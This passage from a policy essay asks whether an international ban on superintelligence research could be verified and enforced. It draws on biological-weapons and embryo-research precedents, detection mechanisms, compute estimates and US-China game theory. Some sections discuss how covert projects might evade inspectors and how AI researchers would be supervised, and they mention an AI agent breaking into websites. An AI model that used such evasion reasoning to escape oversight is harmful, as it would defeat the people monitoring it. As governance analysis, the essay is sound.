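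The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains.

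In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but they couldn't prove it and knew little about the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. That changed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end. The US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

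Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In fact the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but the treaty offered no good way to prove it.

### The record

| Restriction | What it forbids or forbade | Instrument | How breaches came to light | Did the research stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
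| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Two kinds of experiment, then unsafe methods | Voluntary pause, then conditions on funding | No known breach of the pause; a journalist exposed a breach of the guidelines | Yes, for seven months |
| Embryo research in the US, from 1980 | Use of federal money | Funding ban | Few known breaches | No, it moved to private clinics |
| Embryo research in the UK, from 1990 | Growth beyond 14 days | Criminal law and licences | No publicly known breach | Yes, beyond the limit, for over 30 years |
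| Reproductive cloning, from the 1990s | Cloned babies | National laws | No verified breach | Yes, so far |
| Gene-edited babies in China, from 2003 | Altering the genes of embryos for pregnancy | Ministry rules, then criminal law | A journalist found trial documents | Until 2018; no confirmed births since He's project |
| Gain-of-function research in the US, 2014–17 and from 2025 | Federal money for making certain microbes more dangerous | Funding pause, then funding ban | Public dispute over the Wuhan experiment | Partly, for three years and again since 2025 |
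| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Development, production and stockpiling | Treaty without routine inspections | A leak and a defector | Not in the Soviet Union, until at least 1992 |

Journalists, a defector and an accident revealed the major breaches, sometimes years later, while routine inspections revealed none of them. Other breaches may remain undiscovered, so the bans were probably somewhat less successful than the record suggests.

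### Would a ban on AI research hold as well?

Supporters of an AI ban can point out that scientists have given up some powerful technologies. Max Tegmark has cited human cloning. Most biologists who could have attempted it didn't, even where it was legal, because it would have ruined their reputations.

The usual reply, that these biologists had little to give up, explains much of the record. Cloning a baby would have been dangerous and not very profitable, and the 14-day rule forbade something nobody could do. But this reply may exaggerate how unattractive the forbidden work was. Parents already pay large sums for IVF and embryo testing, so a market for edited babies might have developed if the work had been legal and respectable. An early ban can stop an industry from forming and then lobbying against the ban.

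A ban on advanced AI would come after AI companies had become very valuable and many other businesses had come to depend on their products. Recombinant DNA is the closest biological case, because it also became very profitable. Herbert Boyer signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, and co-founded Genentech less than two years later. The pause had ended by then, so he didn't have to choose between observing it and building a company.

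Cook-Deegan compares the 1974 pause to a race in which drivers hold their positions for a few laps, and thinks the drivers would not have accepted a permanent limit on their engines. He expects that scientists would have broken stricter or less flexible guidelines more often. This makes the pause a better precedent for a short halt to AI training than for a ban lasting decades.

AI would also be harder for armies to give up than biological weapons, which are slow and difficult to control. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones. AI can help an army plan operations, find targets and break into enemy computers. The Soviet Union cheated even though its biological weapons were of doubtful use, and a state would have a stronger motive to cheat on an AI treaty because AI is more useful to armies. However, a superintelligence that nobody could control would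 be useless as a weapon, so a government that believed it could not control one would have much less reason to build it in secret.

### People, traces and public opinion

AI is easier to control in one respect because few people can build frontier systems. The alternative treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's research on human-level AI, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. Far more people than that work with human embryos in IVF clinics, and He Jiankui needed only a small team. But many more people can run small experiments on algorithms, and the number of experts could grow quickly if AI systems learned to do their work.

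How much physical evidence AI research leaves also depends on the kind of work. A frontier training run needs a large building full of chips and a lot of electricity. The Soviet Union could hide weapons work in what looked like pharmaceutical factories, but a very large data centre has fewer innocent explanations. An experiment on a small machine leaves about as little evidence as an embryo in a dish. Banned embryo research is easier to notice if it produces a baby, whereas a company can keep a better algorithm in its private code.

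Public revulsion helped enforce the biological bans. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He's experiment within about a day of the news, and Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was his main punishment. AI researchers, by contrast, can win admiration and high salaries for work that might lead to superintelligence. Most respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll opposed building superintelligence for now, but they may still like the chatbot they use every day. A stigma against training chatbots to manipulate children would probably be easier to create, because the victims are easy to imagine.

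### Definitions that worked and definitions that didn't

The bans that lasted without much argument forbade something easy to recognise. Researchers can count the 14 days for which they may grow a human embryo, and a doctor knows whether she has placed a cloned embryo in a woman's womb. The gain-of-function rules depend instead on what an experiment might produce and how much harm that might do. They led to years of argument over a single project, even among people who agreed on what the researchers had done.

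A compute cap resembles the 14-day rule because both replace a difficult moral or scientific question with a number. Britain adopted the rule long before anyone could reach its limit, but companies have already passed the limit in the MIRI draft, so they would resist from the first day. AI researchers could also get around the cap with better algorithms, as scientists got around the 14-day rule with embryo models.

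MIRI's restrictions on algorithm research are closer to the gain-of-function policy. A researcher would have to predict whether a method would "significantly" raise capability, much as a virologist has to predict whether an experiment could make a virus more dangerous. If scientists classified their own projects, as they do under the American policy, many would honestly conclude that their work was harmless. A specialist regulator could make more consistent decisions, but only if it didn't fund the research or depend on its success.

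The bans also differ in how many breaches they can tolerate. The ban on editing babies can reasonably count as a success even though He Jiankui broke it, because his experiment directly affected only three children. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, a single breach could kill everyone. The biological cases are some evidence that a law could delay dangerous AI research, but much weaker evidence that it could prevent every attempt for decades.

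## Could forbidden AI research be detected?

A forbidden algorithm may be a few lines of code tested on a single server, which would be even harder to find than a secret weapons laboratory. Scher's paper on verification lists 28 mechanisms that might help governments detect whatever research they decide to forbid. Scher supports a ban, but in an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), called verification one of the plan's weak points and said the proposed methods were to some extent "a kitchen sink approach".

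### Who might break the ban

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state could run a covert project in secret data centres that other governments might not know about. A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has the skill to do forbidden research, but it generally obeys the law and inspectors know where to find it. An academic or a poorly funded group might continue the research out of conviction, but Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a new kind of AI.

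With a known company, inspectors have to establish what its staff are doing. With the other two, they first have to find out that there is anything to inspect. The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups:

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants and inspections; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
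| Declared organisations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; review of research plans; review before publication; teaching researchers the rules; records that inspectors can request; tests for unexplained gains in a model's ability; secure workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training code for new methods; monitoring of what people ask models to do; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
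| Spread of tools and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing the spread of such AI; protecting existing algorithms and data |

"Declared" means that the owner has registered with the inspectors and accepted monitoring. Some of the 28 measures, such as teaching researchers the rules, wouldn't detect violations, but they would make accidental ones rarer and leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses.

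### How much compute the research needs

Whether inspectors could find a secret project depends largely on how many chips it uses. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) examined the papers that introduced 36 innovations behind the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. From the experiments in those papers, he estimated that about half the innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train the 2019 language model GPT-2. About half would also have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips.

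Eight H100s can perform 10²¹ operations in about 3.6 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, so at 40% of peak the eight together perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the same chips could repeat them in about three and a half hours.

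A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. Work on ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Scher points out that one H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home. A cluster of eight is therefore easy to overlook, while a cluster of 100,000 uses as much as a city. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

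Barnett's figures understate the compute that researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, the secret methods of closed companies, and many of the larger tests of whether an idea still works at scale. But researchers who were short of chips could probably have managed with less. Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount required was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation of this kind would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the typical project would have about 1,000 H100s.

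### Do the important ideas need more?

A count of innovations treats small and large improvements as equal. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much some of the main improvements since 2012 had helped. They trained small language models with and without each improvement and compared the compute needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

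Two other changes seem to matter much more at large scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. The gain would be about 350-fold for the training runs of 2023 if the trend continued to that scale. The other change was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the two changes account for 88% of the gains they can explain at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically.

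Researchers' first rule for dividing compute between model size and training data was wrong, partly because they had studied models that were too small. A covert team with eight chips might make similar mistakes. To test its ideas properly, the team would need a larger cluster, which would be easier to find.

The transformer is a less reassuring example, because its inventors could see that it worked well using a single machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. A covert team could make a similar discovery, although it would need far more compute to get the full benefit. The 350-fold figure is also uncertain, because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters and a small error in the trend would change the result a lot.

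If a ban kept researchers from using ever larger clusters, they might also look for methods that work well on small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that this may be because companies were building ever larger clusters. DeepSeek may already have found methods that need less computing power. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3 with nearly 31 million for a Llama model that was no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

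### How far would people obey?

Even if inspectors missed every small cluster, a ban could slow research a great deal if, as Scher informally guesses, it cut effort to 1–10% of its earlier level.

Suppose progress is proportional to effort and algorithms now improve threefold a year. With 10% of the effort, they would improve by about 12% a year, since 3 to the power 0.1 is about 1.12. A hundredfold improvement would then take about 42 years instead of just over four. With 1% of the effort, it would take more than 400 years.

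That is probably too optimistic. The researchers who carried on might include the most capable ones, working for a well-funded government. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, so losing 90% of the effort might slow progress by less than 90%. But the calculation shows why supporters of a ban don't need perfect detection to gain decades, unless a single covert project could make enough progress by itself.

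### Whistleblowers and interviews

Scher ranks whistleblowers as the highest priority for finding covert projects. An engineer who learned of a secret training run could report it through a secure channel, anonymously if necessary. Officials would check the report against other evidence, protect the engineer from retaliation, and perhaps pay a reward if it proved true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

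A secret government project is unlikely to pay a penalty, so someone else would have to fund the informant's reward. The informant might also have to leave the country. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would cancel any employment contract clause that stopped them from reporting a breach. Scher and colleagues say states could offer money too, but warn that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country.

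Large projects are much more vulnerable to whistleblowers than small ones. If each person on a project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it each year, a project with 200 staff would have an 87% chance of exposure per year, and one with ten staff would have about 10%. But a government would choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who thought of talking, so both figures could be much lower. A lone researcher has no colleagues who could report the work.

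Whistleblowing costs little privacy because it requires no surveillance, though a false report could still bring inspectors to an innocent laboratory.

Interviews would affect many more innocent people. Inspectors would first list people who used to do the forbidden research or now do similar work. They would ask each person about their work since the ban, check the answers against employment records and colleagues' accounts, and investigate contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

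Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Interviewing them all twice a year would mean about 40 interviews every working day, which seems manageable. If inspectors also wanted to cover the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences, they would need about 560 a day.

Interviews might expose forbidden research at a known company, where many employees would have to tell the same lie. They would be much less effective against a covert state project. The MIRI draft would let officials from a researcher's own country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, so a government with something to hide might have someone in the room. Polygraphs would not solve the problem, because scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening people. Interviews might also miss a lone researcher, who might never appear on the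 list of people to interview.

States would seriously intrude on privacy by tracking the careers of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Governments could make the tracking more acceptable by paying some of them to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center has supported former Soviet nuclear researchers in this way since 1994.

### Challenge inspections and resident auditors

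Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can ask the treaty's executive council to clarify the matter. It can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on the other state's territory. The treaty organisation sends a team as soon as possible, and when the team arrives, it tells the host what it has come to inspect. If the host accepts the proposed boundary of the site, the boundary must become final within 24 hours of the team's arrival. Otherwise the team and the host negotiate the boundary.

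No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the host has no right to refuse one. In the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one. States may fear revealing how they learned about a site, or embarrassing themselves if inspectors find nothing.

The MIRI draft adapts this system to AI. A suspected state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the draft's executive council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, so a suspected state with a seat on it could block an inspection of itself. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote. The MIRI draft also lets the suspected state reject individual inspectors and allows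 at most 20 challenge inspections in any country each year.

A challenge inspection works best against a covert state project in a large building, because nobody can remove thousands of chips unnoticed in a day. It would probably fail against a lone researcher, who could be working on one small machine at an address nobody suspects. Inspectors also need some evidence of where to look, which would usually come from whistleblowers or intelligence agencies.

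Foreign inspectors might see military or commercial secrets, and searching someone's home would be even more intrusive. To prevent abuse, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants.

Resident auditors would instead work permanently inside declared organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor could attend research meetings, read plans and experiment records, and check them against what the staff say and what the computers have run. Under the MIRI draft, the auditors would come from the United States and China, so a Chinese official might work inside an American AI company.

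Having foreign auditors read employees' messages would make companies worry about their secrets, and employees might resent it. The auditors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors. A reactor has instruments that show what it is doing, but an auditor could walk past an engineer testing a forbidden algorithm and notice nothing unusual. Auditors could deter a known company from openly running a large forbidden project, but they would not be in a covert laboratory or a lone researcher's office.

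A cheaper option is to require at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. Scher expects signed statements to be useless against a highly competent cheat, but they would make it harder for managers to claim later that they hadn't known.

### Checking code and chips

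An AI reviewer could read far more code than any human auditor. A declared company would submit its programs, experiment logs and research documents. The reviewer would look for forbidden work, such as a new training algorithm, and report to inspectors only what they needed to know about possible breaches. People would read the code only if the reviewer reported one.

An AI reviewer could protect a company's secrets better than human auditors would, provided the reviewer was secure. Inspectors would still need to make sure that the company had submitted everything and that nobody had found a way to fool the reviewer. The reviewer might also be a security risk, because an AI that can recognise new training methods may be good at inventing them.

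False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code each week, one of which breaks the law. A reviewer that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless changes would raise about 100 false alarms a week and at most one real one. Inspectors could check that many at one company, but they would have to look at a lot of lawful research and might start dismissing alarms too quickly.

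Code review would be particularly useful for enforcing a ban on optimising humans, because the forbidden reward would be in the code, while measurements of the chips would reveal very little. Code review can't detect a covert project or a lone researcher who never submits code.

For bans on larger or more efficient training runs, inspectors could check how declared chips are used:

1. The owner tells inspectors what the chips will run, and submits the code for any training.
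2. A reviewer checks that the code uses only known methods, or new ones that have no bearing on frontier AI.
3. While the chips are working, inspectors measure their electricity use and network traffic to see whether these fit the owner's description.
4. Afterwards, inspectors rerun a sample of the work on other chips to see whether they get the same results.

Inspectors could check a fairly small sample of the declared jobs. If 1% were false, rerunning 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher explains that chips sharing a large training run have to exchange updates constantly, while chips running a finished model need to communicate much less. Slow connections would interfere with training but let people keep using existing chatbots. Better decentralised training would make this method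 less effective.

The review of training code could also catch some covert projects. Suppose a secret team discovers a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and wants to use it in a large training run. If all large clusters are inspected, the team must submit its method to a reviewer or settle for a much smaller run. Gundlach and colleagues' findings make this check more valuable, because the biggest improvements may be worth little without a large cluster. However, the check fails if a state has a large secret data centre, and it wouldn't stop small experiments on a lone researcher's own chips.

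These checks would reveal little private information if inspectors only measured electricity and network traffic. But if existing models could do forbidden research, inspectors would also need software to scan people's conversations with the models. AI companies already scan conversations for some dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons. Scher thinks it would be easy to add AI research to the list but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered everything. A government could also use such a system to look for political opponents.

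Much of the detection technology is unfinished. Chips could eventually report the computations they run, but a state that owns them might be able to tamper with the reports. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a government secretly trying to cheat. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site.

### How long would detection stay possible?

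In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. The paper describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder, from chip smuggling to public dependence on AI. Some are reversible. For example, states that refuse inspections today might accept them later. Barnett considers five almost impossible to reverse. One is continued algorithmic progress, because published methods cannot be made secret again.

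Estimates of algorithmic progress cited in *The Closing Window* range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If training a dangerous model took 10,000 H100s today, intelligence agencies could probably find the cluster. But after just under six years of threefold annual progress, 16 H100s could do the same job. At the sixtyfold rate, 16 could be enough after about 19 months, which is less time than the chip controls might take to develop.

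The number of chips might fall more slowly than this. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for very small training runs, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold over roughly a decade, less than computer hardware did. If small clusters keep gaining less than large ones, they would become dangerous later than the simple calculation suggests. But the uncertainty is too large for a government to safely plan on having six years.

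A dangerous model would also be much harder to control once it existed. A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Companies make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett notes that nobody knows how to prove that all of them have been deleted. A government could therefore delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to convince its rivals that it had done so.

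### When AI does the research

Inspectors can currently find a project through its people or its chips. If AI systems could do the research themselves, inspectors would have only the chips to look for. In the earlier whistleblower example, replacing 190 of the 200 staff with AI would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 87% to about 10%. Interviews would also lose most of their value, because there would be few staff to interview. A government would also no longer need to recruit well-known scientists, and foreign intelligence agencies might notice if such people disappeared from public life.

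Estimates of how much a ban would reduce research would also become unreliable if AI systems did the research. Scher's guess of 1–10% is about people and companies that fear prosecution or losing investment. Copies of an AI system have no careers to lose, and a covert project could run as many copies as its chips allowed.

Constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of people, so inspectors could completely supervise AI systems doing research at declared companies. This wouldn't help with a stolen or secretly copied model running on hidden chips. Scher therefore wants governments to stop anyone from developing AI that can do AI research, or at least to stop it from spreading, but doubts that company security could withstand a determined state.

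Automated researchers would still need compute for experiments, and economists disagree about how much this would slow them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from a common model, C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. Under this model, an AI that made algorithms 100 times better would make a small cluster as useful as one 100 times its size. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them, so a covert project with few chips would soon stop improving. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit the alternative better, but they come from research done by humans. Automated researchers could search for algorithms that suit small clusters, so these results can't settle how dangerous a small covert project would become.

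Scher thinks AI will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. In that case, a treaty that relied mainly on interviews and whistleblowers would be out of date from the start. States would have to find nearly all the clusters that could run AI capable of this research, including very small ones, and monitor how they were used.

Barnett concedes that nobody can say when it will be too late, because there is no agreed threshold for the number of untracked chips or the capability of automated researchers. The paper therefore recommends acting early. Governments could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

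Like Scher, Barnett works at MIRI and wants a halt. When nobody knows the deadline, "act before it is too late" is a weak argument for an expensive policy, but it is a much better argument for these cheaper steps. Even a government that only wanted to slow AI down would need to know where the chips were, and they will be harder to find after companies have sold many more to small buyers.

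## Would rival states agree to a ban and enforce it?

Inspectors can check compliance with a ban only if governments have accepted it. A government that stops AI research alone risks falling behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Whether the United States and China could agree to stop together depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is.

### The race as a game

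Suppose each country either stops work towards superintelligence or races to build it. For illustration, the present situation scores 0, winning the race scores +10 and losing it scores −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which averages out to 0, and loses 2 points for the effort, so each expects −2. Assume for now that superintelligence is safe for whoever builds it. The American score comes first in each cell.

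| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **US races** | +10, −10 | −2, −2 |

If China stops, the United States gets 10 by racing and 0 by stopping. If China races, the United States loses 2 by racing and 10 by stopping. Racing is therefore better for each country whatever the other does. Both race and lose 2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both stopped. A promise to stop wouldn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

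Now suppose both governments believe there is a 90% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the winner, and score that outcome as −100. The earlier scores apply only in the other 10% of cases. A country that races alone has an expected score of 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 0, 0 | −91, −89 |
| **US races** | −89, −91 | −90.2, −90.2 |

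If China stops, the United States does far better by stopping too. Neither country gains by being the only one to break an agreement to stop, so the agreement is stable. But if China is racing anyway, the United States does slightly better by racing, because winning would still be worth something if everyone survives. Each country therefore wants assurance that the other has stopped.

The same arithmetic gives the amount of assurance a country needs at other levels of risk:

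| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone | How sure a country must be that its rival has stopped |
|---|---|
| 0% | Stopping never pays |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 1% |

If the risk of catastrophe is below about 9%, a country should race whatever its rival does. Verification therefore matters most to governments that are moderately worried, because a government that expects catastrophe hardly needs inspectors, and one that sees no danger wouldn't sign a ban on these grounds however good the inspectors were.

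The results depend on the scores, which are invented. If a government scored extinction as −1,000, the 9% would fall to about 1%. The calculation also assumes that two racing projects are no more dangerous than one. Competitors may skip safety work to move faster, which would strengthen the case for stopping.

### Which table do leaders believe?

Much of the argument about whether a treaty is realistic is about which table is correct. Dean Ball's offhand figure of 0.01% fits the first table, and the views of MIRI's staff fit the second. They could agree on all the game theory and still disagree about whether China would keep a treaty.

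American officials mostly talk as if the first table is right. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on 20 November, using "SI" to mean AI, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We must stay ahead" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). But Trump also worried that the technology "may be too super", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

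Xi Jinping's view is less clear. He told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A leader might say this whether he feared extinction or expected to keep control without much trouble. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

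An agreement is much less likely if only one government sees the danger. Suppose the United States thinks the second table is right and China thinks the first is. China then races whatever the United States does, and the United States races too because it expects this. Neither government can observe what the other believes, and either could exaggerate its fears to make the other slow down. Talks about the risks might bring their views closer, but inspections would be better evidence than leaders' statements.

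### The coalition in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries did not, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The MIRI draft is therefore meant to have worldwide membership.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement. They could admit other states that have significant power or some influence over AI development, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A small council would probably make the agreement work better, but most countries would be expected to obey rules written by two rivals.

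Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions and visa bans, and lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a project to build superintelligence.

These measures would probably work against a small country that imports its chips, but they would be much riskier against Russia, which has nuclear weapons and long experience of sanctions. If the United States or China cheated, no higher authority could punish it, and the other's main remedy would be to resume its own research. That might be enough if inspectors caught the cheating within months, because the cheat would gain only a short lead, but not if the project stayed hidden for many years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

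Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips to keep some unmonitored AI capacity. Long public negotiations could therefore make the ban harder to enforce. Governments might also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors, even if they were doing no banned research there.

### Chips as a lever

The US company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC's most advanced factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. A few other firms supply the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few suppliers, governments could count new chips as they left the factory, which Barnett considers much easier than finding chips already sold.

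So far the United States has used export controls to hold China back rather than to enforce a ban. On 16 November it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). China threatened countermeasures.

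China also controls materials that its rivals need. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So each country can damage the other's industry, and a dispute over chips could easily spoil negotiations about AI safety.

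Nobody knows how long the American advantage in chips will last. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can get under licence, as China tries to develop its own. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Bessent wants tighter export controls, so he has a reason to stress how well they work. Trump worries that if the United States stops selling chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Both men could be right, because the controls slow China down now but also encourage it to build a chip industry that the United States can't cut off.

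Barnett notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature. But China might need less time, because it would be reproducing a process that already works elsewhere.

If China succeeded in building its own chip industry, the United States and its allies could no longer enforce a ban by threatening to cut off China's chip supply. The United States and China together could still deny chips to almost everyone else, as long as China tracked its factories' output and let foreigners check the count. A Chinese chip industry would therefore weaken a ban imposed on China much more than one China had agreed to.

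### Threats and deterrence

A threat of punishment can make a ban stable even if both governments think superintelligence is safe. In the first table, a country that races while its rival stops gains 10 points. If the rival has a 50% chance of finding out, and would respond with sanctions or sabotage that take away 25 points, the expected penalty is 12.5 points, so cheating loses 2.5 points on average. Both countries could keep the agreement and stay at 0 instead of racing and ending up at −2.

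The threat has to be believable, however. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to comply. Sabotage has some precedent. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Iran replaced them, so the attack only delayed the programme.

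An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war. A government would risk that only if it thought superintelligence was at least as bad, and its rival would know this. So a threat to attack is most believable from a government that already accepts the second table. A threat of sanctions is more believable because sanctions would do less harm to the government imposing them, but a country that expects to dominate the world by winning the race might put up with them.

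### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a ban. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry for a slower pace. When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). China had another reason to keep going because it was courting other countries with open-source AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

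However, Roytburg reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. At the end of Xi's visit, they announced that they would continue it and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. They didn't agree on a name for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

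It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but Xinhua's account mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have held one without publicity, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

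The meeting did change Trump's position. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Frudd reports that he told Fox News both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as these didn't "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would probably rule out a halt to frontier development, because investors have already put so much money into AI companies.

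Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The governments haven't explained how they would monitor it, and they would still have to decide which military actions count as major. The agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't restrict research, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition to build better AI.

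The incident channel may prove more useful for a future ban. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Officials on both sides would practice collecting sensitive information from companies and sharing some of it with a rival, which a research ban would require on a much larger scale.

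McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can allow. The guardrails announced since then go a little further on paper. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could show whether the guardrails have any practical effect.

### Countries without a frontier developer

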